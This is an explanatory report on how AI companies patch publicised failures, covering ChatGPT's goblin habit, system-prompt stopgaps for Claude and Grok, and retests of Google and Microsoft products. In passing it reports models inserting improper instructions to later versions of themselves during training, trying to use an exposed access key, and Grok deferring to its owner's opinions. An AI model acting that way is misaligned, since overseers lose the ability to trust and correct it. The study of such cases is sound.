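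Their test has 756 items, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each item pairs a historical event with a group of people who took part in it, and records which racial groups or genders were present and which predominated. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, proposed the events and labelled them using Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 items and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

For each item, the researchers requested an image of the participants' faces, first plainly and then with an added phrase. One phrase asked for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups). The other set a condition, roughly "if all individuals can be" a participant regardless of skin colour or gender. A program then assigned every face to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders, and compared the result with the historical record.

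The accuracy score in the table below is the share of racial groups on which the image and the record agree, including groups absent from both. For example, if everyone at an event was white and the image shows white, Black and East Asian people, the two agree on five of the seven groups, so the score is 71%. The last column converts the paper's measure of excess diversity into a number of groups.

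| Request to DALL-E 3 | Accuracy on racial groups present | Average surplus of racial groups per image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| With the conditional phrase | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| Same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both phrases made the images less accurate, though the images from plain requests weren't very accurate either. Stable Diffusion's accuracy on race also fell by 3 to 5 points. Across all the race items, the phrases made about 55% of the images more diverse, and nearly two thirds of those also became less accurate.

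Overall, Wan and colleagues report a 181.66% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity and an 11.03% loss of accuracy. The first figure is the average of four relative increases for DALL-E 3: about 50% and 63% for race, and two of just over 300% for gender, where a small starting value inflated the percentages. The paper also prints identical gender scores for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion under one of the phrases, which looks like a copying error. The race results are therefore safer to rely on, and they show the same conflict on a smaller scale.

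As a remedy, the researchers also had a language model look up who took part in the event and add this to the request, so the image model received the facts along with the diversity instruction. With facts from Wikipedia, DALL-E 3 became more accurate than it had been without any diversity instruction. Telling the language model to think step by step, without supplying facts, helped less. In one case it correctly identified the participants as all men, then generated a plan to change that.

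The lookup also works for events that nobody has complained about, which a list of corrected answers could not do. So something close to a general fix was feasible in 2024, though it required an extra search and an extra model call for each picture. But every item in the test is historical. The researchers did not check whether the fix still produces a range of people when a user asks for football players, which was the reason for Google's tuning. Google has not said whether its own fix worked this way.

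### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI has given a far more detailed account of ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, which began with a reward signal for its "Nerdy" personality. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increases did not alarm the company, which doesn't give the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare.

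A larger increase came with GPT-5.4 in early 2026. This time the investigators sorted the answers by the personality the user had selected. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy answer contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as any other answer. The remaining third of the mentions came from users who had not selected that personality.

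The personality's system prompt called for playful language, but the part OpenAI has published does not mention goblins. To find out where they came from, the company used Codex, its programming tool, to examine answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning and compare, for each task, those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

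The comparison was between answers to the same task, so the task's subject cannot explain the difference. The reward may still have responded to something that usually accompanies mentions of goblins, such as a jokey tone. This hardly matters for the repair, because training would have made the word more common either way.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also grew without it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the model learns to mention goblins, some of its answers are used to train the next model, and that model picks up the habit even if nobody rewards it. In the training examples for GPT-5.5, the company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

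OpenAI tracked the spread during training, but it doesn't report an experiment in which it removed the reward, retrained the same model and counted how often it mentioned goblins. The nearest substitute comes from a university laboratory, where Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two small open models on answers that always contained the word "goblin". Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, and the researchers then measured how often the model used the word under the other prompts.

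How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", a version of Meta's Llama mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under that prompt and in 51% under the others. After training under a prompt called "Playful Mentor", it mentioned them about 62 percentage points more often under that prompt than under the others. Zhao and colleagues think that a model has a default character which influences its answers under every prompt, and that a habit spreads if the training prompt evokes something close to that default. Across four habits, the further a training prompt was from the default, the more the habit tended to stay confined to that prompt (the correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other).

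This seems to fit the goblin case badly, because Nerdy was also a playful mentor and its talk of goblins spread beyond that personality. A further experiment suggests why. Lessons taught under special prompts spread more widely when the researchers had already trained the model on something else under its default prompt. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, and OpenAI's models also learned from their own earlier answers. That makes the company's explanation more plausible, although the laboratory models were very small and learned to mention goblins from written examples instead of a reward.

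### Why one instruction was not enough

Besides retiring the Nerdy personality, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added a stopgap instruction to Codex, where employees had noticed the goblins immediately.

Willison (2026) published the wording of the instruction on 28 April, a day before OpenAI published its account. The instruction forbids the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Without the attention this line attracted, OpenAI might have explained itself later or not at all, and the instruction would have remained a quiet fix.

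The instruction was an easy fix for the existing model, but it applied only in Codex. Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, reported a rise in creature words in its own traffic, where no such instruction applied. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena's statement, which independently confirms that the habit was real.

The changes to training were meant for future models. If OpenAI had relied on the instruction alone, the next model would have learned the same habit from the goblins in its training examples, and someone would have had to write the same instruction again. Making only one of the training changes would probably not have been enough, because removing the reward leaves the old examples in place, and filtering the examples does not stop the reward from producing new ones.

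OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Outsiders can use it to ask the same model the same questions with and without the stopgap and measure its effect. They very rarely get such an option, and normally have to guess what the product was like before a change.

The goblin habit itself is hard to measure. Shortly before OpenAI explained the cause, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested five GPT models on several short questions, asking each question ten times, with and without the Codex prompt. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The author concluded that the habit probably did not come from reward training, but later added a link to OpenAI's account, which showed that it did.

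Ten runs without a goblin are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for repeated riddles. The prompts were also a poor choice, because one-word replies leave little room for a habit of slipping metaphors into longer answers. However, GPT-5.5 called goblins "bad" in all ten runs without a system prompt and "good" in all ten with the Codex prompt. Some part of that prompt reversed an answer that OpenAI presumably did not want to change, but the line about goblins may not be the cause, because the prompt contains much else.

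### Whether the goblins went away

OpenAI claimed only that its changes to training made goblins less likely to appear too often or in the wrong places. Its published chart ends with GPT-5.5, which came too early to benefit from those changes. Testing whether they worked requires a model from the next generation, such as GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026.

There seems to be no published goblin count for it. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on such habits up to 1 October and found few comparable measurements of the newest models. In September, OpenAI published side-by-side examples of how two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, had become clearer and less reliant on stock terms. Wu and colleagues point out that these examples were selected and don't measure how often the habits occur.

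The habit has probably faded a good deal, because many users were eager to find more goblins by the spring of 2026 and would likely have reported them. A lack of reports is weak evidence, though, and a proper check would not be difficult. Wu and colleagues propose measuring the share of answers in which a word occurs and, separately, the share in which a human reader judges it out of place. The second measure is necessary, as the frogs show, because a model that never mentioned any animal would do very well on the first but could not help a zoologist.

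### Stopgap instructions for Claude and Grok

In the spring of 2025, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 contained several lines that were evidently responses to well-known mistakes. In one, Anthropic told Claude to number each letter, word or character before stating a total. In another, it told Claude to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word from the user's message, to check that the puzzle was not a new variant. People often embarrass chatbots by changing a detail of a famous riddle, so that the model gives the familiar answer when it is no longer correct.

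Both lines prescribe a method that should work for any word or any puzzle, rather than an answer, so a stopgap instruction can at least target a whole class of failures. Another line in the same prompt stated that Donald Trump was the president and gave the date of his inauguration. It corrected only one fact, which the model could not have learned because its training data ended too early.

Both lines were gone from Claude 4's prompt in May 2025, yet the model still counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly. If training had made the counting line unnecessary, it could have done so in several ways. Anthropic may have trained the model on counting in general. The model may have learned, as part of a broader improvement, to work through such questions without being told to. Or the training data may have included the strawberry question itself, which was all over the internet by then. That last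 would be a narrow fix, and asking about strawberries could not detect it. There is even less evidence about the puzzle line.

Willison (2026) reports in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the Opus 4.6 prompt still had a line about who was president in February 2026. Without it, the model would deny that Trump was president, because its information was outdated and it knew he had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line in April with Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026, almost certainly because the newer training data contained the missing fact.

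The same comparison shows that the prompt for Opus 4.7 no longer included the instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison writes that this was "presumably" because the new model no longer had the habit. However, the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, included the instruction again. Fable and Opus are different models, so the habit may have persisted in only one of them. It may also have returned in a later round of training, or Anthropic may have removed the instruction too early. Removing a stopgap is therefore uncertain evidence that anyone has fixed the fault.

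Developers also keep adding new lines to their prompts. People who want an embarrassing screenshot often force a chatbot to answer a controversial question with "yes" or "no". The prompt for Opus 4.7 now says that Claude can decline to give a one-word answer and explain why. Because the line targets this technique for producing viral failures, it also covers questions that nobody has asked yet.

xAI went further than Anthropic in one respect, by publishing changes to Grok's prompt together with an explanation of the faults behind them. In July 2025 it described two problems with Grok 4. One was the search for its own surname that produced "MechaHitler". The other appeared when users asked "What do you think?". The model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was made by xAI, and it then looked up what the company or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the subject.

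Willison (2025) quotes the new lines. Grok had to base its answers on its "independent analysis", not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. On questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, it had to distrust outside sources and avoid searching. Both instructions are much broader than the trigger prompts. A model that avoids searching for facts about itself may also miss accurate recent information as well as memes.

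xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the rule against searching. The obvious explanation is that users could still obtain the bad result by explicitly requesting a search, though xAI may simply have been cautious. Because it made its edits in a public record with the exact wording, outsiders can at least see that the first version needed an addition. They cannot see how well either version worked, as the company published no test results with them.

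### From stopgap to retraining

A quick fix may be only the first step. It protects users for the weeks or months that retraining takes, and the developer removes it once retraining has made it unnecessary. This is the best reply to the criticism that companies suppress the embarrassing example and then lose interest. On this view, outsiders who test a product just after a viral failure will often find a narrow fix because they are testing before the retraining is finished.

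The cases support this reply to different degrees.

| Fault | Quick measure | Later change | Evidence that the later change repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's historical images | Pause on all images of people | New image model, tests and limits | Google reports progress but gives no scores |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Instruction in Codex | Reward removed, training data filtered | Changes documented, effect on later models not measured |
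| Claude's letter counting | Instruction in the system prompt | Instruction gone with Claude 4 | Inferred from the removal and one question |
| Claude on the US president | Instruction in the system prompt | More recent training data | Strong, since the new data cover the missing fact |
| Claude's "genuinely" and "honestly" | Instruction in the system prompt | Removed for Opus 4.7, present again for Fable 5.1 | Doubtful |
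| Grok's surname and opinions | New lines in the system prompt | None documented | None |

The goblin case is the only one in which the developer has described both steps and the reason for each. It is good evidence that the sequence happens and that at least one large company looks for causes even when the fault is trivial, but it doesn't show how common the sequence is. The president line is the clearest success, but the fault behind it was also the easiest to fix, because the next batch of training data supplies a missing fact even if nobody is trying to fix the fault.

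Retraining also doesn't guarantee a general fix. If engineers add only the trigger prompt and its correct answer to the training data, they can truthfully say they fixed the problem in training, but the fix could be as narrow as a line in the system prompt and much harder for outsiders to see.

### What developers choose to tell

The failures that developers explain are not a random sample. OpenAI calls the goblins "delightful or annoying", depending on whom one asks, and the story made its researchers look curious and competent. The blocked names involved threats of lawsuits, and OpenAI said very little about them. Legal risk is a plausible reason for the difference. Embarrassment alone doesn't seem to prevent disclosure, since xAI published its changes after its chatbot called itself "MechaHitler".

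Companies also have a reason to wait until they have solved a problem before describing it, which makes repairs look more successful than they are. OpenAI adopted a policy in September 2026 that works against this. Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, reports that the company now intends to publish misbehaviour by its models soon after observing it, even if it has not explained or corrected the behaviour. The first six reports included a made-up citation and an attempt to use an exposed access key. In another, an unreleased model inserted improper instructions to its later self 27 times while summarising its work during long training tasks, which no outsider could have discovered. OpenAI still decides what is worth reporting, but readers can now compare some unsolved cases with the solved ones.

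The Chinese company Xiaomi gave an unusually precise account of a repair the same month. Its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released on 22 September, tended to repeat the same tool calls (requests to outside programs). Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi replaced the model three days later under the same name, and then published the exact time of the switch and its method of counting repetitions. Testers can use the time to separate old results from before and after the repair. The method counts a repetition only if two calls within one response have the same tool name and the same contents, so the company's figures leave out calls repeated with small changes.

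## What outsiders found when they retested repaired products

Outsiders can check a repair without the company's help by trying the product again. Journalists did this with Google's search summaries about liver tests, the search function in Google Photos, and Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. In each case, the company had changed its product after a public failure and explained very little, though none of these products is strictly a chatbot.

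### Liver tests in Google's AI Overviews

A version of Google's Gemini model writes AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary results of many searches. The Guardian reported at the start of January 2026 that some of them gave misleading medical advice. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, is dated 2 January.

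One of the Guardian's examples was the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, the summary took no account of the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Worse, it didn't mention that people with serious liver disease can have normal results, as Vanessa Hebditch, who works for a liver charity, pointed out. A reader with normal results might wrongly feel reassured and skip a follow-up appointment.

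The British Liver Trust (2026), a charity, writes that it identified this problem in early 2025. Google seems to have left the summary up for most of a year, then removed it within nine days of the Guardian's first report. Journalists checked the searches at least three times around the removal, most recently for Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026). In the table, "lft" stands for liver function test.

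| Check | "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests" | "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian, published Sunday 11 January | No summary | Summary |
| TechCrunch, a few hours later | No summary | No summary |
| Gizmodo, Tuesday morning | No summary | Not reported |

The Guardian's result looks like a very narrow fix, because the published questions no longer produced a summary while other requests for the same numbers did. TechCrunch's result, which TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) relays, makes this less certain. Google may have widened the fix during those hours. It had said that it was reviewing the "lft" examples, so it could have added them to whatever list held the first two. But Google may also have made one broader change to liver test queries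 that had not reached every server when the Guardian tried its variants. Or the summaries may have come and gone by themselves.

Judging the last possibility requires knowing how often a summary disappears between runs of the same search. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. When they repeated a search on different days, successive runs agreed on whether a summary appeared in 95.9% of cases. Most of that agreement came from searches with no summary in either run, since only about 14% of all searches produced one. If the disagreements, about 4% of the pairs, split evenly between summaries that appeared and summaries that vanished, then about 2 in every 14 summaries were gone at the next run.

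Google almost certainly switched off summaries for the two published questions on purpose. Summaries can easily disappear by chance, but chance poorly explains the Guardian's results, which reversed the usual pattern. In the data from Xu and colleagues, Google showed summaries for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and only 9.5% of the others. The Guardian got none for two full questions but did get them for two strings of keywords.

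Chance is a more likely explanation for TechCrunch's result, since short keyword searches often get no summary anyway. The two newsrooms may also have searched from different countries, which can change the results. The study's rates are only a rough guide here because about half of its searches were about sports.

A tester could have told these explanations apart by repeating all four wordings every few minutes that Sunday, along with similar questions about kidney or thyroid tests. If Google had added entries to a list, the "lft" summaries would have stopped at one moment while the kidney summaries continued. If it had rolled out a change gradually, the same wording would have produced a summary on some tries and not on others until the change reached every server. Nobody appears to have published such a series of tests.

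Google removed the summary but may not have improved what its models would write about liver tests. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* notes that Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-like form of search, so a reader could get a generated answer with one more click.

### Google's reply and later tests of health summaries

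Google would not say what it had done, telling The Independent that it does not "comment on individual removals within Search". It added that when summaries miss context, it works on broad improvements and also takes action under its policies where appropriate. This answer is consistent with a general fix, a narrow one, or both.

Google also said that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in "many instances" the information "was not inaccurate" and high-quality websites supported it. The company gave no figures, and other examples may have failed the review. The reply also largely fails to address the complaint, which was mostly about missing context. Every number in a list of reference ranges can be correct for some people and still mislead a reader to whom it doesn't apply.

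The charity's account of the change shifted during January. Hebditch first welcomed "the removal" of the summaries. On 29 January the charity's chief executive welcomed "improvements" in them, and the charity wrote that Google had "adjusted" them. Google may have brought the summaries back in a better form by then, or the charity may have been describing the same event more loosely. The charity published no test. Both women warned that a differently worded question might still bring up a misleading summary.

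A much larger test of health summaries followed in September 2026. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with physician-written marking criteria. Google returned summaries for 96.4% of them, so it had clearly not withdrawn the feature from health questions in general, at least in the United States.

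For 2,065 of the questions that got summaries, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions made at least one such claim. One example was the advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The language model GPT-4.1 graded the summaries, and in a check on 3,000 examples it agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another.

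Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the summaries lost, and incorrect statements for the other 11%. This was the same weakness Hebditch had described, now found across thousands of other questions. The summaries did much better in emergencies, referring people to care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of cases.

None of this shows whether the summaries had improved since January, because nobody had put the same questions to Google before. An earlier audit, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), covered 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy, but it used different questions and measures. It measured, for instance, how often the AI summary was inconsistent with another answer box on the same page (33% of cases).

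Nobody seems to have published a retest of the four liver wordings after January, either. The charity, now called Liver UK, was still asking the British government in November for safety standards for AI-generated health information (Liver UK, 2026).

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google Photos sorts pictures by content so that users can search for, say, dogs or beaches. In 2015, soon after its release, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped using the label, and one of its engineers said the company was "working on longer-term fixes".

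*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) quotes two former employees who said the error occurred because Google had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few employees to test the feature before its release. A general fix would therefore have required more varied training photos and testing on many faces, neither of which was needed to remove the label.

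More than two years later, WIRED tested Google Photos with 40,000 images, including many of animals, for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). The app found pandas and poodles without trouble but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company blocked all four words. The filter applied only to those words, so users could still find a capuchin or a colobus monkey if they left "monkey" out of the search. WIRED also uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas, some of which turned up under "forest", "jungle" or "zoo".

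The New York Times repeated the exercise in 2023 with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. By then the gap was wider.

| Search word in Google Photos | WIRED, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found |

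With only 44 images, the app might have missed one baboon by accident. But Google's spokesman confirmed that the company had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". A filter that began with a few words had grown to cover most primates, so people with holiday pictures of baboons lost a useful feature.

The newspaper found nearly the same gap in Apple Photos. The app returned results for "gorilla" only when the word itself was visible in a picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. The gap was at least four years old. In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum, an iPhone user complained that a search for "monkey" found nothing. A search for "animals" brought up the monkeys, so the software had evidently classified them as animals. Apple may have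 learned from Google's embarrassment and blocked the words in advance, though it has never said so.

#### The insult and the recognition

Whether the app insulted anyone again is a separate question from whether its recognition improved, so the tests by WIRED and The New York Times don't prove that Google never fixed the problem.

There is no well-known report of Google Photos labeling a person a gorilla after 2015. Blocking the label would prevent that error whether or not the app's image recognition improved. The wider failure, image software mistaking Black people for animals, recurred elsewhere. A person familiar with the matter told The New York Times that Google's Nest security camera had made this mistake in internal testing years later, and that Google fixed it before customers had access. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*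 also reported racist labels from both companies' software. Google replied that its work against unfair bias is "never complete".

Google's software could probably identify a gorilla in a picture of one. WIRED noted that Google let some of its other publicly available systems detect gorillas. In 2023 Google Lens, which identifies objects in photos, would not name a gorilla but returned other pictures of gorillas as visual matches.

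The other ability is to avoid mistaking a person for a gorilla, which was the original failure. Neither publication tested it, and no outsider could have tested it in Google Photos, because the block would hide any such error. Google says it has worked with experts and used more diverse sets of images. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, guessed in 2023 that both companies could by then tell primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations. He may well be right, given how much image recognition has improved since 2015.

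There is still a good argument for leaving the block in place. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while" because few people need to search for gorillas and the insult does real harm. Her case is stronger because Google Photos had so many users, 500 million in 2018. Suppose, hypothetically, that each user stored 1,000 pictures of people and the software mislabelled one picture in ten million. It would still produce 50,000 insults, so even a very good repair might not have been good enough for Google to restore the word.

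But Mitchell argues for a temporary measure, and the block was still there eight years later. It also covered far more than the offending word.

The 2023 results may be out of date for both apps, and nobody seems to have published a newer gorilla test. Google has since combined the old search with Ask Photos, which uses Gemini to answer questions about a user's pictures. Apple announced in June 2026 that it had rebuilt the search system behind Photos, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rebuilds Search Infrastructure Across Platforms* (2026).

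Evidence about Google Photos is limited. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) describes complaints about Ask Photos, including trouble finding photos of a monkey at the zoo. But users complained about its results in general, so this isn't evidence of a block. Google still filters searches of people's own pictures. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) reported that the app blocked "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints", even in places where the drug is legal.

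### Copilot Designer's blocked terms

In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. He found that short, seemingly harmless prompts could produce violent or sexualised pictures. For example, "pro-choice" alone produced images of demons and monsters. He asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool, but it did not, so on 6 March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. CNBC published his findings the same day.

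CNBC tested Copilot Designer again two days later. The tool now blocked "pro choice", "four twenty" (slang for cannabis) and the misspelling "pro choce", all of which had appeared in CNBC's first article. It also blocked "pro life". A request for children playing assassins with assault rifles, which had worked earlier that week, now failed.

Other problems from the first article remained. The prompt "car accident" still produced images of pools of blood and distorted faces, and "automobile accident" still produced images of women in revealing clothes on top of wrecked cars. The tool still drew Disney characters in political and military scenes. CNBC's second article names fewer than ten prompts. Microsoft told CNBC that it was continuously monitoring the tool, making adjustments and adding controls to strengthen its safety filters, but did not list what it had blocked.

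The misspelling, "pro choce", is the most suggestive detail. Somebody may have copied the prompts from the article into a list of forbidden terms, including the typo. However, a filter that tolerates small spelling mistakes would also have caught it. CNBC could have distinguished between these explanations by trying a misspelling it had never printed, such as "pro chioce". If that had still produced pictures, the copied list would be the better explanation.

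The other refusals suggest a somewhat wider change. "Pro life" wasn't among the published examples, so somebody at Microsoft probably added it as the obvious counterpart to one that was. A request for armed children can be worded in many ways, so its refusal suggests a rule or a classifier more than a fixed phrase. Microsoft seems to have combined narrow and broader measures within two days, but CNBC didn't publish enough prompt variants to show how much the broader ones blocked.

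Blocking more words would also have been a bad remedy for the remaining failures. People have many innocent reasons to ask for a picture of a car accident, such as making a road safety poster, and a block would turn them all away. The blocks on "pro choice" and "pro life" already turned away anyone designing an ordinary campaign leaflet. To fix the failures and keep such prompts usable, Microsoft would have had to change what the image model draws or inspect each finished picture.

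### What a handful of tries can establish

One failing variant is enough to show that a repair is incomplete, if it belongs to the same failure class. "Lft reference range" clearly does, because it is a request for the same numbers as the blocked questions. "Car accident" and "pro choice" are less clearly related, because the image model could have failed on them for different reasons. The car pictures therefore show that Microsoft had not dealt with everything Jones reported, but not that its fix for "pro choice" was narrow.

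A few tries provide very little information about how common such failures are. The Guardian's published check covered four wordings, two of which still produced a summary. Even if those four were a random sample of all the ways to ask about liver tests, the true share that produce a summary could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Agnoli and colleagues measured 22.2% on 2,065 summaries. Sampling makes that figure uncertain by only about two percentage points, though errors in the automated marking add to the uncertainty.

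WIRED's 40,000 images made it very unlikely that the app had simply overlooked every gorilla, but they didn't help much in showing how many other words Google had blocked. The reporters were testing search words and reported results for only a couple of dozen, so a reader could not estimate the number from those.

The harm is even harder to count. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance injures someone, no record of it exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. An outsider who finds a misleading summary about liver tests cannot find out how many patients read it and stayed home instead of seeking care.

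A retest also cannot show what a company changed. An empty search for "gorilla" could mean that Google had blocked the word, that its software no longer recognised apes, or that the search was broken. Microsoft's OneDrive is an example of the last, since it found nothing for any animal The New York Times tried. The newspaper could rule out a broken search at Google only because its searches for cats and kangaroos had worked. The block is certain because Google's spokespeople confirmed it both times.

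## Retesting old failures on later models

If developers mostly fix the examples that embarrass them, published failures should disappear faster than similar unpublished ones. This is hard to check because later models tend to be better at everything, so old failures vanish whether or not anybody works on them. People also publish failures because the answers were wrong, and some of the same prompts will get a right answer by chance on a second try. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group of similar failures that nobody publicised. Most reruns lack one, including those in a well-known 2022 dispute about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI offered before ChatGPT.

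### What the 40 contractors did

In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith reported asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. It answered yes twice and no once, and once replied that it depended on whether he had a TV. On 18 March he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times. Smith had meanwhile read that OpenAI used about 40 contractors to label data. In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion*, he concluded that the contractors were cleaning up GPT-3's answers by hand.

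Smith then made up new questions. GPT-3 answered that a box is easier to catch than an angry cat because boxes are larger, and that there is no definitive answer on whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. A day later it answered both questions properly. But when he asked whether a box or a match is better for starting a fire, it again answered that there was no definitive answer. He took this as confirmation that somebody had corrected only the exact questions he had typed.

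The statistician Andrew Gelman publicised the suspicion on his blog. OpenAI then told a reporter that it did not hire copywriters to edit the model's answers. Gelman changed his headline, and Smith accepted that he was wrong.

By March OpenAI had made a newer model the default, which explains the improvement since January. The overnight changes are harder to explain. GPT-3's answers varied from run to run, and another user who repeated the campfire question got "a match" on some tries and "either" on another. But Smith listed seven questions that improved together, which is unlikely to be chance unless he left out others that did not improve. OpenAI may also have changed the model or its settings that night.

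*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what the contractors actually did. The paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. The contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to a prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

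So the contractors did their work before the user asked anything, and the trained model wrote its answers without them. This training could still produce a narrow fix, though it differs from editing answers by hand. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's Playground, so a question that somebody typed there to embarrass GPT-3 could reach a contractor and become a training example. OpenAI also trained the model on the written examples 16 times, although it had begun to overfit after the first pass, fitting those examples at the expense of new ones. That much repetition makes it easier for a model to memorise particular answers.

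Even so, the training clearly had general effects. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch false answers, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

Some of the questions in TruthfulQA were chosen because GPT-3 failed them. If InstructGPT's training had only repaired known failures, the model should have improved much less on the other questions. Ouyang and colleagues found that it improved only a couple of percentage points less on those. They also found that it still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question.

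### Six prompts or eighty

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected a larger set of GPT-3's mistakes. For an article in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, they had it continue about 80 short stories, most of them at two settings. In one story, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 solved the problem by sawing the door in half.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the failures from that article on the newest version of GPT-3 and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Davis and Marcus responded by rerunning their whole set in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022).

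| Test | Runs | Right | Flawed or half right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Marcus, 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 16 | 70 |
| Davis and Marcus, June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 8 | 32 |
| Alexander, June 2022 (old failures only) | 6 | 4 (67%) | 1 | 1 |

Neither rerun is precise. The measured rise from 45% to 50% is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18. Alexander's result looks much better, but a model that gets half of such prompts right will get at least four out of six right about a third of the time.

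Davis and Marcus also point out that Alexander tested only old failures, and so could detect improvement but not deterioration. They found some deterioration. For example, GPT-3 correctly worked out in 2020 that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but in 2022 it answered five. They agree that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers, though their strict marking scheme hardly reflects this.

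Their list of results allows a rough comparison between famous and obscure prompts. Alexander's six had appeared in the magazine, while most of the others were only in an online supplement. When Davis and Marcus reran the prompts, the new GPT-3 got three of the six and 37 of the other 74 right, half of each group. All six had failed in 2020, so they improved more than the rest, as narrow fixing would predict. But the obscure prompts that failed in 2020 may have improved just as much, and the published totals don't separate them from those GPT-3 had already got right.

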